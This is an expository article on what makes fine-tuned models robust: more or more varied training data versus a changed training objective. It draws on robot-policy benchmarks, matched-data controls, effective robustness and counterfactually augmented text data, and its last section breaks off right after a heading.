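# More Data or a Different Objective: What Makes Fine-Tuned Models Robust

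## What vanilla fine-tuning, more data and robustness mean

Fine-tuning is the further training of a model that has already been trained on a large, general dataset. A developer collects examples of the behaviour they want, usually far fewer than the original training used, and adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match them. Loosely speaking, the fine-tuned model is robust if it keeps working when its inputs differ from those examples. If it doesn't, the developer can change the examples or change the objective, which is the quantity that training minimises. Many published methods change both at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

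The problem is easy to see in robots. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, ran a VLA named π0.5 on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. The model turned on a stove in every trial when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% of trials when told to "switch on the hot plate". The gap can be almost as large when both instructions say "stove". In another pair, "fire up the stove" worked every time and "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. Watts and Cui searched for such pairs, so these are extremes, but ordinary rewording can still lower the success rate a lot. When Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran 4,092 episodes with reworded instructions, the success rate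 of a model named VLA-Adapter fell from 98.2% to 46.8%.

A developer can gather more demonstrations, preferably with different wordings, or add a penalty to the loss whenever two equivalent instructions lead to different actions. The evidence does not show in advance which will work better. The standard remedy is to relabel demonstrations with extra phrasings, and Watts and Cui attribute a 20% relative gain on naturally phrased requests to it. But the policy they measured, π0, had already been trained this way, and it still put the eggplant on a sponge 69% of the time when the instruction said "purple eggplant" and only 8% of the time when it said "eggplant". For a different policy, OpenVLA, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* that training on paraphrased instructions removed the drop in performance on reworded instructions, and that adding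 a consistency term made no measurable difference.

Yin and Zhang trace failures on reworded instructions to the model's architecture rather than its data or loss. They ran VLA-Adapter on a reworded instruction, swapped one internal feature for the one that the original wording produces, and saw success rise from 60% to 96%. The network apparently had the information about the task, but the part that outputs actions failed to use it. They then rebuilt that pathway and trained it on the original instructions with the original loss, which brought success on reworded instructions to 70.9%. So any comparison of data with objectives has to keep the architecture fixed.

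### What the vanilla loss rewards

Vanilla supervised fine-tuning (vanilla SFT) trains a pretrained model to predict given target outputs, with no added term in the loss. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, write the loss for one prompt and response. Averaged over N examples it reads:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

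Here x_i is the i-th input, y_{i,t} is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) of its target output, T_i is the length of that output, and θ is the model's parameters. The inner term is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, given the input and the correct tokens so far. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11. OpenVLA uses the same loss because it outputs actions as tokens. Other robot policies predict continuous movements and use a different imitation loss, which is also an average over demonstrations.

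The parameters enter this formula only through the model's probabilities on the N training inputs. The released OpenVLA checkpoints for LIBERO were fine-tuned on exactly ten instruction strings per group of tasks, one for each task. A policy that maps the meaning of a sentence to a movement and a policy that only matches the characters have equal losses if both reproduce the demonstrated actions on those ten strings. How either policy responds to an eleventh string depends on pretraining, the architecture and the path the optimiser took.

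The loss has other limitations. Because it is an average, a kind of input that makes up 2% of the examples carries roughly 2% of the weight, however badly the model does on it. No term compares the model's outputs for two versions of the same input. The loss also ignores how probability is split among the wrong tokens, so it penalizes a harmless wrong token and a dangerous one equally.

### Three things that "more data" can mean

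We can treat the training examples as draws from a distribution P. Vanilla SFT minimises the average loss on these examples, which estimates the expected loss under P.

Collecting more examples of the same kind increases the data volume, N, but doesn't change the distribution, P. The estimate gets better and the model overfits less. But if some cue predicts the right answer in 95% of cases under P, it will still do so in a sample ten times as large, and the minimum of the expected loss stays the same.

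Adding examples of new kinds changes P itself by widening data coverage, the range of situations, wordings or solution methods in the training set. Coverage can grow without new demonstrations. *CoTinyVLA* (2026), a project on a small robot policy, expanded 40 instructions into 800 paraphrases and, for each training sample, replaced the original instruction with a paraphrase with probability 0.8. Leaving out the paraphrases lowered performance on reworded instructions by 12.3 points and changed nothing on six other kinds of test, such as altered scenes, so the benefit was limited to the kind of variation added. Adding coverage of one kind can also reduce accuracy on another. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested this in vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text, by replacing ordinary training images with images containing misleading cues while keeping the size of the set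 constant. As the share of misleading images rose, accuracy on unseen misleading cues rose and accuracy on ordinary images fell.

More passes over the same examples add parameter updates without changing N or P. This is easy to confuse with increasing data volume, since doubling a dataset at a fixed number of passes also doubles the updates. Real data collection tends to change N, P and the number of updates together. A team that records another thousand demonstrations will probably include new operators and kitchens, and then train for longer.

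### Where data ends and the objective begins

A change of objective keeps the training examples the same but changes the loss function. The distinction from a change of data is less clear when someone trains on altered inputs with the ordinary loss. If a developer adds random noise to images, or paraphrases to a set of instructions, and saves the result to disk before training starts, that is a change of data, even when the paper describes it as a robustness method.

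Adversarial training is hard to class as either a change of data or a change of objective. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) describes the classic version, which finds the small pixel change to each training image that most increases the current model's loss, then applies ordinary cross-entropy to the changed image. The second step can be read as vanilla SFT on unusual data, but nobody could have prepared that dataset beforehand, because the altered images depend on the model's parameters at each moment of training. The whole procedure amounts to minimising the worst loss within a small neighbourhood of each image. It therefore seems reasonable to class adversarial training as a change of objective, and adding random noise as a change of data. The TRADES variant is easier to classify because it adds an explicit penalty for differing predictions on the clean and altered images. According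 to the *Guide*, either version takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning when it uses ten search steps per image, so giving methods equal data does not equalise their computation.

The same ambiguity arises with language models. Vennemeyer and colleagues compare six fine-tuning objectives on shared data, but two of them keep the SFT loss and change the prompts. Conditional fine-tuning puts a control token before the input. Inoculation prompting adds a request for some bad behaviour to part of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will show the behaviour only on request. Preference methods need a rejected response for each preferred one, which is extra data that vanilla SFT does not use.

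The main families of robustness objective are these:

- Worst-case losses, of which adversarial training is the best-known, minimise the loss on the most damaging permitted version of each input.
- Group-robust losses minimise the loss of whichever known group of examples currently has the highest.
- Consistency training penalises different responses to two inputs that differ only in something irrelevant.
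- Regularisation towards a reference model penalises the fine-tuned model for drifting away from its starting point.
- Preference optimisation raises the probability of a better response relative to a worse one, and it becomes a robustness objective when the worse response is, say, compliance with an attack.
- Risk-averse losses average over only the worst share of outcomes, which gives rare failures more weight.

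An older result from image classification is a reason for some caution about the whole list. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common testbed of seven datasets for algorithms designed to be accurate in new environments. They found that plain minimisation of the average loss, carefully implemented, reached state-of-the-art results on all seven.

### Kinds of robustness and how researchers measure them

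"Robustness" covers several properties, and a gain in one need not bring a gain in another.

| Kind | What differs at test time | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shift | Unmodified inputs from another source, such as a new hospital or a later year | Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy |
| Misleading cues | A shortcut from the training data now points to the wrong answer | Worst-group accuracy |
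| Rewording | Other words with the same meaning | Answer-change rate, or the drop in success |
| Worst-case perturbation | A small alteration that an attacker has searched for | Accuracy under attack |
| Jailbreak resistance | A prompt designed to get past a model's refusals | Attack success rate |
| Transfer | A task absent from the fine-tuning data | Success rate on the new tasks |

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several, including labelling two sentences contradictory because one contains "no" or "never". Average accuracy hides this failure. Suppose a model scores 90% on 900 test items where the cue agrees with the answer and 40% on 100 items where it disagrees, for an overall accuracy of 85%. If training on more examples of the same kind raised accuracy on the large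 group to 97% but left the small group at 40%, overall accuracy would rise to 91.3% while worst-group accuracy stayed the same. Testing on out-of-distribution (OOD) data does not always expose shortcuts either. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found that some OOD question-answering sets measure reliance on shortcuts less well than an ordinary in-distribution test, partly because the same shortcuts work in both.

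For rewording, the answer-change rate is the share of items on which the model's answer changes when only the wording changes. This rate can be high even when accuracy stays the same. For example, if 15 of 100 answers go from right to wrong and 15 others go from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged, but at least 30% of the answers have changed. In practice, accuracy often falls too. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 28 of 34 language models did worse on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

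A low change rate can be misleading, because a model that ignores the instruction will never respond differently to a paraphrase. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) replaced the object named in the instruction with another, and the robot policy mostly carried on with the original task, picking up alphabet soup when the instruction asked for butter. Benchmarks also differ in how far they reword instructions, so a score on one can be a poor guide to a score on another. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) contrasts one benchmark that turns "pick up the mug" into "grab the mug" with another that calls a plate "the flat surface used for holding food".

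Blur, noise and compression fall between natural shift and worst-case perturbation, because somebody modifies the image on purpose but doesn't search for the most harmful change. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), Saxena, Suglia and Minervini applied 133 such settings to vision-language models. A strong reduction in brightness lowered scores by 1.6 points on average and a mild glass blur lowered them by 8.1, so how severe a distortion looks is a poor guide to its effect. Their "worst-case drop" is the largest drop among those 133 settings, a much weaker test than an attacker's search. Similarly, Vennemeyer and colleagues compute attack success rate from five prompting tricks and a fixed classifier that judges the responses, so a low rate shows only that a model resists those five tricks.

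The properties also interact. When Watts and Cui gave π0.5 deliberately convoluted instructions, its success fell from 97% to 47% on tasks from its fine-tuning set, but only from 52% to 48% on other tasks. Judged by the drop alone, the policy looks more robust on the tasks where it was less successful to begin with. For π0, they found that searching for the best phrasing of each task shrank the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks from 21 points to 3, so part of what looked like poor transfer was sensitivity to wording. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), tests of rewording and visual change ranked the same robot policies differently.

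### Effective robustness

Another problem with OOD accuracy is that models that do better on the standard test tend to do better on shifted tests too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy falls by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

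To separate the two effects, they plotted standard accuracy against shifted accuracy for 78 ImageNet classifiers with no special robustness training. On suitably rescaled axes the points fell close to a straight line. That line gives a baseline β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with standard accuracy x, and effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond it:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\right)$$

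If the line predicts 68% OOD accuracy for a model with 80% standard accuracy, and 80% for a model with 90%, the pair above have effective robustness of +7 and −4 points. A model that goes from the first point on the line to the second through fine-tuning gains 12 points of OOD accuracy but no effective robustness. A model can also rise above the line by getting worse on the standard test, so Taori and colleagues pair effective robustness with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention produces. On a test of near-identical video frames, for example, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness.

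*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to more than 3,000 models and several kinds of shift. Training on random subsets of an image dataset, from 1% to 80% of it, or stopping training at different points only moved models along the line. For those shifts, then, more data and longer training improved accuracy on the shifted data only as much as the gain in standard accuracy predicted. In the 2020 study, the only intervention that raised effective robustness on several natural shifts was training on larger and more diverse data. Size alone did not guarantee an improvement, as one model trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line.

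The line is an empirical regularity that sometimes fails. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from training, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. A more basic objection concerns the test sets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the line can come from pooling dissimilar OOD examples, some of which break the pattern when taken separately. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further, arguing that many popular benchmarks contain no harmful shift in the misleading cue. If that is right, a model can be on or above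 the line and still depend on a shortcut, and only a test on examples where the shortcut fails would reveal it.

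## How matched-data controls separate data from objective

A well-chosen test can show that a fine-tuned model no longer relies on a shortcut, but not which part of the training made the difference. Suppose a team fine-tunes a robot policy on paraphrased instructions, using a risk-averse loss, and success on reworded instructions rises from 46% to 80%. The paraphrases, the loss and the extra training time could each have produced some of those 34 points. To find out, the team has to train more models, each without one of these components. A matched-data control is a run of this kind that gets the same amount of data and training as the full method but lacks the component credited with the gain.

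### Adding one ingredient at a time

A full comparison has five arms, all starting from the same pretrained model. Four of the arms are trained, each for the same number of optimiser steps. The success rates below are invented.

| Arm | Training examples | Loss | Success on reworded instructions (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | None | None | 46% |
| Vanilla SFT on the original data | 1,000 demonstrations, original wording | Vanilla | 48% |
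| Vanilla SFT on more of the same | 2,000 demonstrations, original wording | Vanilla | 50% |
| Vanilla SFT on the new data | 1,000 with original wording, 1,000 with paraphrases | Vanilla | 74% |
| New objective on the new data | The same 2,000 as in the row above | Risk-averse | 80% |

Each row differs from the previous one in only one way. Further training on familiar data adds 2 points, using more of that data adds another 2, wider coverage adds 24, and the new loss adds 6. If a paper reported only the first and last rows, readers could mistakenly attribute the entire 34-point gain to the new loss.

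Leaving out either middle row would also make the effects impossible to separate. Without the arm trained on more data of the original kind, the new data would appear to add 26 points over the original data, with no way to tell how much of that came from having twice as many demonstrations. If the vanilla arm on the new data were missing, the results would show only a 30-point gain from the paraphrases and the loss combined.

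### The two-by-two comparison

The 6 points credited to the new objective apply only to training on the new data. Its effect might be larger or smaller on ordinary data, so the team needs one more arm that uses the new objective with 2,000 ordinary demonstrations. Suppose that arm scores 53%. The four arms with 2,000 demonstrations then form a table of two datasets by two objectives, again with invented numbers.

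| | Vanilla loss | New objective | Effect of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 50% | 53% | +3 |
| New data | 74% | 80% | +6 |
| Effect of the data | +24 | +27 | |

Let Y be the score of an arm, with subscripts for its data (ord or new) and its loss (V for vanilla, R for the new objective). The data effect, the objective effect and their interaction are:

$$E_{\text{data}} = Y_{\text{new},V} - Y_{\text{ord},V} = 74 - 50 = 24$$

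$$E_{\text{obj}} = Y_{\text{ord},R} - Y_{\text{ord},V} = 53 - 50 = 3$$

$$I = (Y_{\text{new},R} - Y_{\text{new},V}) - (Y_{\text{ord},R} - Y_{\text{ord},V}) = 6 - 3 = 3$$

These add up to 30 points, the whole difference between vanilla SFT on ordinary data and the full method. The interaction is the part of the gain that appears only when the new data and the new loss are used together. Because it can't be credited to either one alone, one team can fairly report that the loss adds 3 points and another that it adds 6. If both separate effects were near zero and the interaction were large, the method would need both the new data and the new loss.

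The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the new data alone raises success from 50% to 75%, the new loss alone does the same, and together they reach 90%. In percentage points, the interaction is −10, so the two changes seem to interfere with each other. In odds (successes per failure), each change triples the odds, from 1 to 3 and then from 3 to 9, so there is no interaction. A negative interaction in percentage points may therefore mean only that success was near the top of the scale, with little room left to improve.

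Some objectives can't be tested in every cell of the table, because they need paired inputs or rejected responses, which an ordinary dataset usually lacks. The experiment can then measure only what the objective adds on the new data, so it can't show how the objective's effect depends on the data.

### What a control can match

"The same amount of data and training" can mean several things, and a control usually cannot equalise all of them at once.

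| Quantity | Problem if it differs between arms | Problem that can remain or arise if it is equal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One model meets situations that the other never sees | A method that needs several responses per prompt still gets more text |
| Examples | The larger set reduces overfitting | Near-copies count as much as independent examples |
| Tokens | One model learns from more text | The arm with longer responses gets fewer examples |
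| Optimiser steps | One model moves further from its starting point | The smaller dataset gets more passes |
| Gradient compute | One arm does more processing per example | The cheaper loss gets more steps and may overfit |
| Source of the target responses | One model imitates a better teacher | The shared teacher may answer some prompts worse than others |
| Tuning effort | One arm gets better settings | The settings on trial may suit one loss and not the other |

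When two datasets differ in size, training runs with the same batch size can't match in both the number of steps and the number of passes over the data. With ten examples per step, three passes take 300 steps on 1,000 examples and 1,200 steps on 4,000. Fixing both runs at 600 steps gives six passes over the smaller set and one and a half over the larger. The model trained on less data may then overfit, which makes the extra data look more valuable than it is.

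A control that processes each example once can't match both the data and the computation of an objective that needs several passes per example. Li and colleagues faced this problem when they added a consistency penalty to OpenVLA. The penalty compares the model's predictions under the original instruction and a paraphrase, so every step needs a second pass through the network. Their control took the same number of steps and used a paraphrase for about half of its samples. This matched the mix of wordings but gave the control one pass per step instead of two. Doubling the control's steps would have matched the number of passes but also doubled the number of training samples.

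The source of the target responses matters most for language models, because developers often have a stronger model write the responses in a new dataset. Vanilla SFT on those responses can help simply because the model imitates a better one. If the same stronger model also answers the original prompts, the new dataset loses that advantage. Responses written by an older version of the model can instead teach outdated behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on rollouts, which are complete responses that it samples itself, so a fair vanilla arm needs access to those rollouts too.

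Papers tend to give the least detail about tuning effort. When Li and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold and trained for 5,000 steps instead of 2,000, success with the original instructions fell from about 82% to about 76%, both for the policy trained on paraphrases and for its control. If they had changed these settings for only one policy, the comparison would have partly measured the effect of the settings.

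The quantity to match depends on which resource is scarce. A team that can't record more demonstrations should match the number of examples, and a team with plenty of data but few processors should match the amount of computation.

### Paraphrased instructions for OpenVLA

The OpenVLA study is a good example because it has most of these arms. Li and colleagues started from the released policy for LIBERO-Spatial, a group of ten tasks in which the robot must find a particular black bowl and put it on a plate. They trained it for another 2,000 steps of eight samples each on its own 432 demonstrations. They kept the images and demonstrated actions but replaced the instruction in every sample with one of 210 paraphrases, 21 for each task. The matched control used the same demonstrations, steps and settings but kept the ten original instructions.

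They then ran each policy from the same 250 starting states, with the original instruction and with a paraphrase that stayed fixed throughout the episode. They also tested phrasings that no policy had seen in training.

| Policy | Original instruction | Paraphrase | Effect of a paraphrase | Withheld phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 85.6% | 47.6% | −38.0 | 57.6% |
| Vanilla SFT, original instructions (control) | 82.8% | 50.8% | −32.0 | 56.4% |
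| Vanilla SFT, paraphrased instructions | 81.6% | 83.6% | +2.0 | 83.6% |

Each effect in the fourth column compares a policy's success on paraphrases with its own success on the original wording, so a loss can shrink because the policy gets better on paraphrases or because it gets worse on the original wording. The control's loss is 6 points smaller than the untouched policy's, but this overstates the benefit of extra training, because only 3.2 of those points come from higher success with paraphrases and 2.8 come from lower success with the original instructions. The policy trained on paraphrases also lost 4.0 points of success on the original wording, which makes its +2.0 higher than it would otherwise be.

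Comparing the two trained policies directly avoids the problem. Their success rates differ by 32.8 points on paraphrases (95% confidence interval 25.6 to 40.0) but by only 1.2 points on the original wording. Both policies minimised the same cross-entropy on the same actions for the same number of steps. Only the instruction strings differed, so the 32.8-point gap comes from the data rather than the loss. It reflects wider coverage of wordings rather than more data, because no new demonstrations were recorded. The 16,000 samples amount to less than a third of one pass over the roughly 53,000 recorded time steps, so the policy needed little training on the new wordings.

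The consistency penalty tests the effect of the loss separately from the data. It adds to the loss the symmetric KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the predictions under the two wordings. Training with the penalty reduced this divergence from 6.62 nats (the natural-log unit of information) to 0.06 for each part of the action. Yet the penalised policy succeeded on 81.6% of paraphrase episodes, compared with 83.6% for the policy trained only on paraphrases and 78.4% for the control with half paraphrases. The penalty probably made little difference to success because the vanilla loss already pushes the predictions for every wording of a task towards the same demonstrated action, and so towards each other.

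The study fills only three of the four cells in the two-by-two table, because the penalty needs paraphrases and the original data has none. It also doesn't test training on newly recorded demonstrations with the original wording. Those demonstrations would still contain only ten instruction strings, so they seem unlikely to help much with paraphrases.

### Held-out wordings, seeds and noise

The paraphrases in the main test had also appeared in training, so the policy might have memorised 210 strings instead of ten. The withheld phrasings, which are more conversational and include polite openings and filler words, test for this. The policy trained on paraphrases did just as well on them, but the untouched policy also did better on them than on the other paraphrases, so the better measure of transfer is the 27.2-point gap between the two trained policies. Typing errors and irregular capitals,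 which were absent from the training set, lowered the score of the policy trained on paraphrases by 6.8 points and that of the untouched policy by 28.8. Language models generated all of these phrasings, and people instructing a robot may use wordings that the models didn't produce.

A result from one training run could also be luck. With a second random seed, Li and colleagues measured a paraphrase effect of −2.0 points after training on paraphrases and −36.8 for the control. They repeated the experiment on LIBERO-Goal with OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger variant of the policy. Training on paraphrases changed the effect from −10.4 to 0.0, while the control's was still −10.0. An effect of 0.0 means the policy did equally well with both wordings, but training had lowered its success with the original wording from 100% to 96.8%. It therefore still did 3.2 points worse on paraphrases than it had done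 on the original instructions before training.

Even the same policy doesn't give the same result twice. When they ran one OpenVLA-OFT configuration twice from the same 500 starting states, 4.2% of the episodes ended differently. If d is the share of episodes whose outcome differs between two arms and n is the number of episodes, a standard approximation gives the smallest difference that a test at the 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time:

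$$\delta_{\min} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With d = 0.042 and n = 500, this comes to 2.6 points, which matches the study's figure. Two runs of base OpenVLA differed on about 8% of 250 episodes, which gives 5.0 points. The experiment was therefore easily large enough to confirm a 33-point effect of the data but too small to rule out a modest benefit from the consistency penalty. The penalty changed success on paraphrases by between −7.2 and +3.2 points compared with training on paraphrases alone.

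### Checking that the model still reads its input

Another check is whether a policy withstands rewording only because it ignores its instructions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA-OFT kept nearly all of its success on one group of tasks, LIBERO-Object, when the instruction was blank. But a blank instruction is unlike anything in the training data, and a policy might fall back on a default behaviour when it receives one. Li and colleagues instead gave each policy the instruction for a different task, leaving the scene and the criterion for success as they were. From this they computed the share of a policy's success that depends on the instruction:

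$$\text{language share} = \frac{\text{success with correct instruction} - \text{success with wrong instruction}}{\text{success with correct instruction}}$$

On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 98.0% of the time with the right instruction and 96.4% with the wrong one, so its language share, the fraction of its success that depended on the right instruction, was only 2%. Its stable performance there when instructions are reworded is therefore no evidence that it understands paraphrases. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, it never succeeded with the wrong instruction, and the share was 100%. For base OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, the share was 97% both before and after training on paraphrases, so that policy did not become robust by ignoring its instructions.

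The policy trained on paraphrases may still have become too tolerant of changes in meaning. One of the researchers checked 240 paraphrases by hand and judged that 78 of them changed the task. A policy that follows instructions closely should complete the original task less often when given one of those 78. The control's success rate on the original task fell 40.2 points on the task-changing paraphrases and 25.9 on the rest, a gap of 14.3 points. The paraphrase-trained policy's rate fell 1.9 points on the task-changing paraphrases and rose 4.9 on the rest, a gap of 6.8. The labels may have been too strict, or training may have taught the policy to overlook some real differences in meaning, and one person's labels aren't enough to tell which.

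*LIBERO-Plus* also reports further training of a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 67.9% to 79.5% across all the perturbations, and from 55.6% to 92.8% under changed camera views. The baseline is the released policy, so the gain combines the effects of more demonstrations, more varied scenes and more training. Extra training steps alone did little for base OpenVLA on paraphrased instructions, so they are unlikely to explain the 37-point gain under changed camera views, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more demonstrations from that of more varied ones. Success on reworded instructions rose by 4.8 points, but without a wrong-instruction test, one can't tell whether the policy was paying more attention to the instructions.

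### Counterfactually augmented data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton ran into the same problem in text classification some years earlier. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), they paid people to edit film reviews so that positive reviews became negative and negative ones positive, with no unnecessary changes. In ordinary reviews, the word "horror" tends to accompany a negative verdict and "romantic" a positive one. The editors left such words alone, so each word appeared in both positive and negative reviews and no longer predicted the label. The researchers did the same for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs used to train models to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither.

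Their study already had size-matched controls. BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews after training on 1,700 original film reviews plus 1,700 edited ones, and 80.0% after training on 3,400 originals. It gained about 4 points on Yelp reviews and Twitter posts as well. The results on SNLI were harder to interpret:

| Training set | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs |
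|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 pairs, original and edited | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Training on edited pairs improved accuracy on edited test pairs more than training on sixty times as many ordinary pairs did. But the edited test pairs came from the same editing process as the edited training pairs, so the test was in-distribution only for the model trained on edits. It therefore couldn't show whether the edits would help with text from other sources.

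Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran that test with RoBERTa, another pretrained language model. They trained it on the 8,300-pair augmented set, on random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs that the editors started from. They made 20 runs with varied settings for each round of training, and tested the models on MNLI, which poses the same task on text from ten other sources. The augmented set beat the 1,700 originals but did no better than 8,300 ordinary pairs. If they had compared the augmented set only with the originals, the edits would have looked successful, even though 6,600 more ordinary pairs helped as much.

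The model trained on edits even scored lower than both of the others on one test, which appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase contains a negation but does not change the correct answer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an existing association between negation and contradiction. They also found that the augmented set contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in an ordinary set of equal size. An edited pair repeats most of the pair it came from, so matching the number of examples did not match the variety of the text.

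If edits are cheaper than new examples, it may make more sense to match the money spent. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied this with yes/no questions about short passages. They grouped each original question with its edited versions. If a group contains c questions, an edit costs a fraction r of a new question and there are C groups, then the total budget, in units of one new question, is:

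$$b = (1 + (c-1)\,r)\,C$$

With groups of four, a budget of 1,500 yields 1,500 questions if an edit costs as much as a new question, and 3,000 if it costs a third as much. At equal numbers, edited questions were about as useful as independent ones on two of three test sets. When an edit cost at most 60% as much as a new question, the same budget produced a better model. Khashabi and colleagues put the cost of their own edits at 20 cents, compared with perhaps 60 cents for a new question. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that editing an inference pair takes about as long as writing one, so editing may not save money for such pairs.

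Automatic generation could make edits even cheaper. *AutoCAD* (2022) uses a language model to produce them and keeps only those to which a classifier assigns the intended label. The labels then depend on the classifier, and if it relies on a shortcut, it may reject some of the edits that would have corrected that shortcut.

A later explanation for the mixed results is that editors change too few kinds of things. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) give the example of changing "eating" to "drinking" in a hypothesis. This flips the label and leaves every other word the same, so only the verb predicts the label within that pair. A model trained on many such pairs learns to rely on verbs and may miss a contradiction that depends on "two" becoming "three". Joshi and He prove that, in a simplified linear model, incomplete editing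 can be worse than none. With all variances and signal strengths set to 1, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the squared signal in the features that truly determine the label.

The same pattern appeared on SNLI with training sets of 1,400 examples each. A model trained only on edits that inserted words reached 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary pairs. But it did worse than that model on edits that replaced words (67.8% against 75.2%) and on edits involving negation (55.0% against 69.3%). Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He increased the number of edit types while keeping the training set the same size. Making the set larger did not have the same effect. Its advantage over ordinary data levelled off, which suggests that the additional edits mostly repeated existing types.

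## Why more examples of the same kind can leave a shortcut in place

Ordinary demonstrations can be as repetitive as Joshi and He's edits. Suppose a robot must pick up whichever of two objects the instruction names. In every demonstration the operator steers the arm towards the named object, so that object also looks larger in the camera on the robot's wrist. A policy could learn to follow the instruction, or it could learn to reach for whatever looks larger. The argument that more demonstrations won't separate the two has three premises:

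1. Vanilla SFT compares policies only by their predictions on the training examples.
2. On every training example, the shortcut (the larger object) and the real evidence (the instruction) lead to the same action.
3. Additional examples from the same source also have this property.

The two policies therefore have equal loss on a thousand demonstrations and on a million. More of the same data can't rule the shortcut out, but a model won't necessarily learn it, because pretraining or some other influence may still produce a policy that follows the instruction.

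Real data usually contain a few examples that contradict the shortcut, so the second premise is a little too strong. The table compares perfect agreement with 99% agreement for two hypothetical policies. One follows the instruction perfectly, and the other uses only apparent size, assigning the larger object a probability equal to the rate of agreement.

| Agreement | Examples | Contradicting examples | Their weight in the average | Loss of the size policy | Loss of the instruction policy |
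|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.056 | 0 |
| 99% | 20,000 | 200 | 1% | 0.056 | 0 |

At 99% agreement, the size policy has a loss of 0.01 on each example where the larger object is correct and 4.6 on each example where it isn't, for an average loss of 0.056. Doubling the dataset doubles the number of contradicting examples, but they still make up 1% of the data, so the gap in average loss between the policies stays at 0.056.

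Training may not find the instruction policy, even though that policy has the lower loss here. A real model may misread instructions. If it identifies the named object only 98% of the time, with matching confidence, its loss is 0.098, and relying on size alone gives a lower average loss at any sample size. Using both cues would lower the loss further, but that policy would also rely heavily on size. A large network can also use the shortcut for the 9,900 ordinary examples and memorise the 100 exceptions, so its training loss approaches zero while it still fails on new exceptions.

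This kind of memorisation seems to happen in practice. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned an image classifier to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.9%, show blond men, so being male is a good cue for dark hair. The classifier reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on every combination of hair colour and gender. On test images, its accuracy was 94.8% overall and 41.1% on the worst combination.

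More data of the same kind still reduces estimation error. Going from 100 to 200 contradicting examples cuts the random error in the average loss on such cases by about 29%, and it gives the model more exceptions to memorise. More data also helps when a small sample would have missed the exceptions altogether. If one demonstration in a thousand contradicts the shortcut, a set of 125 has a 12% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 1,000 has a 63% chance. The third premise fails if the new demonstrations also widen data coverage.

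### How much the evidence adds to the shortcut

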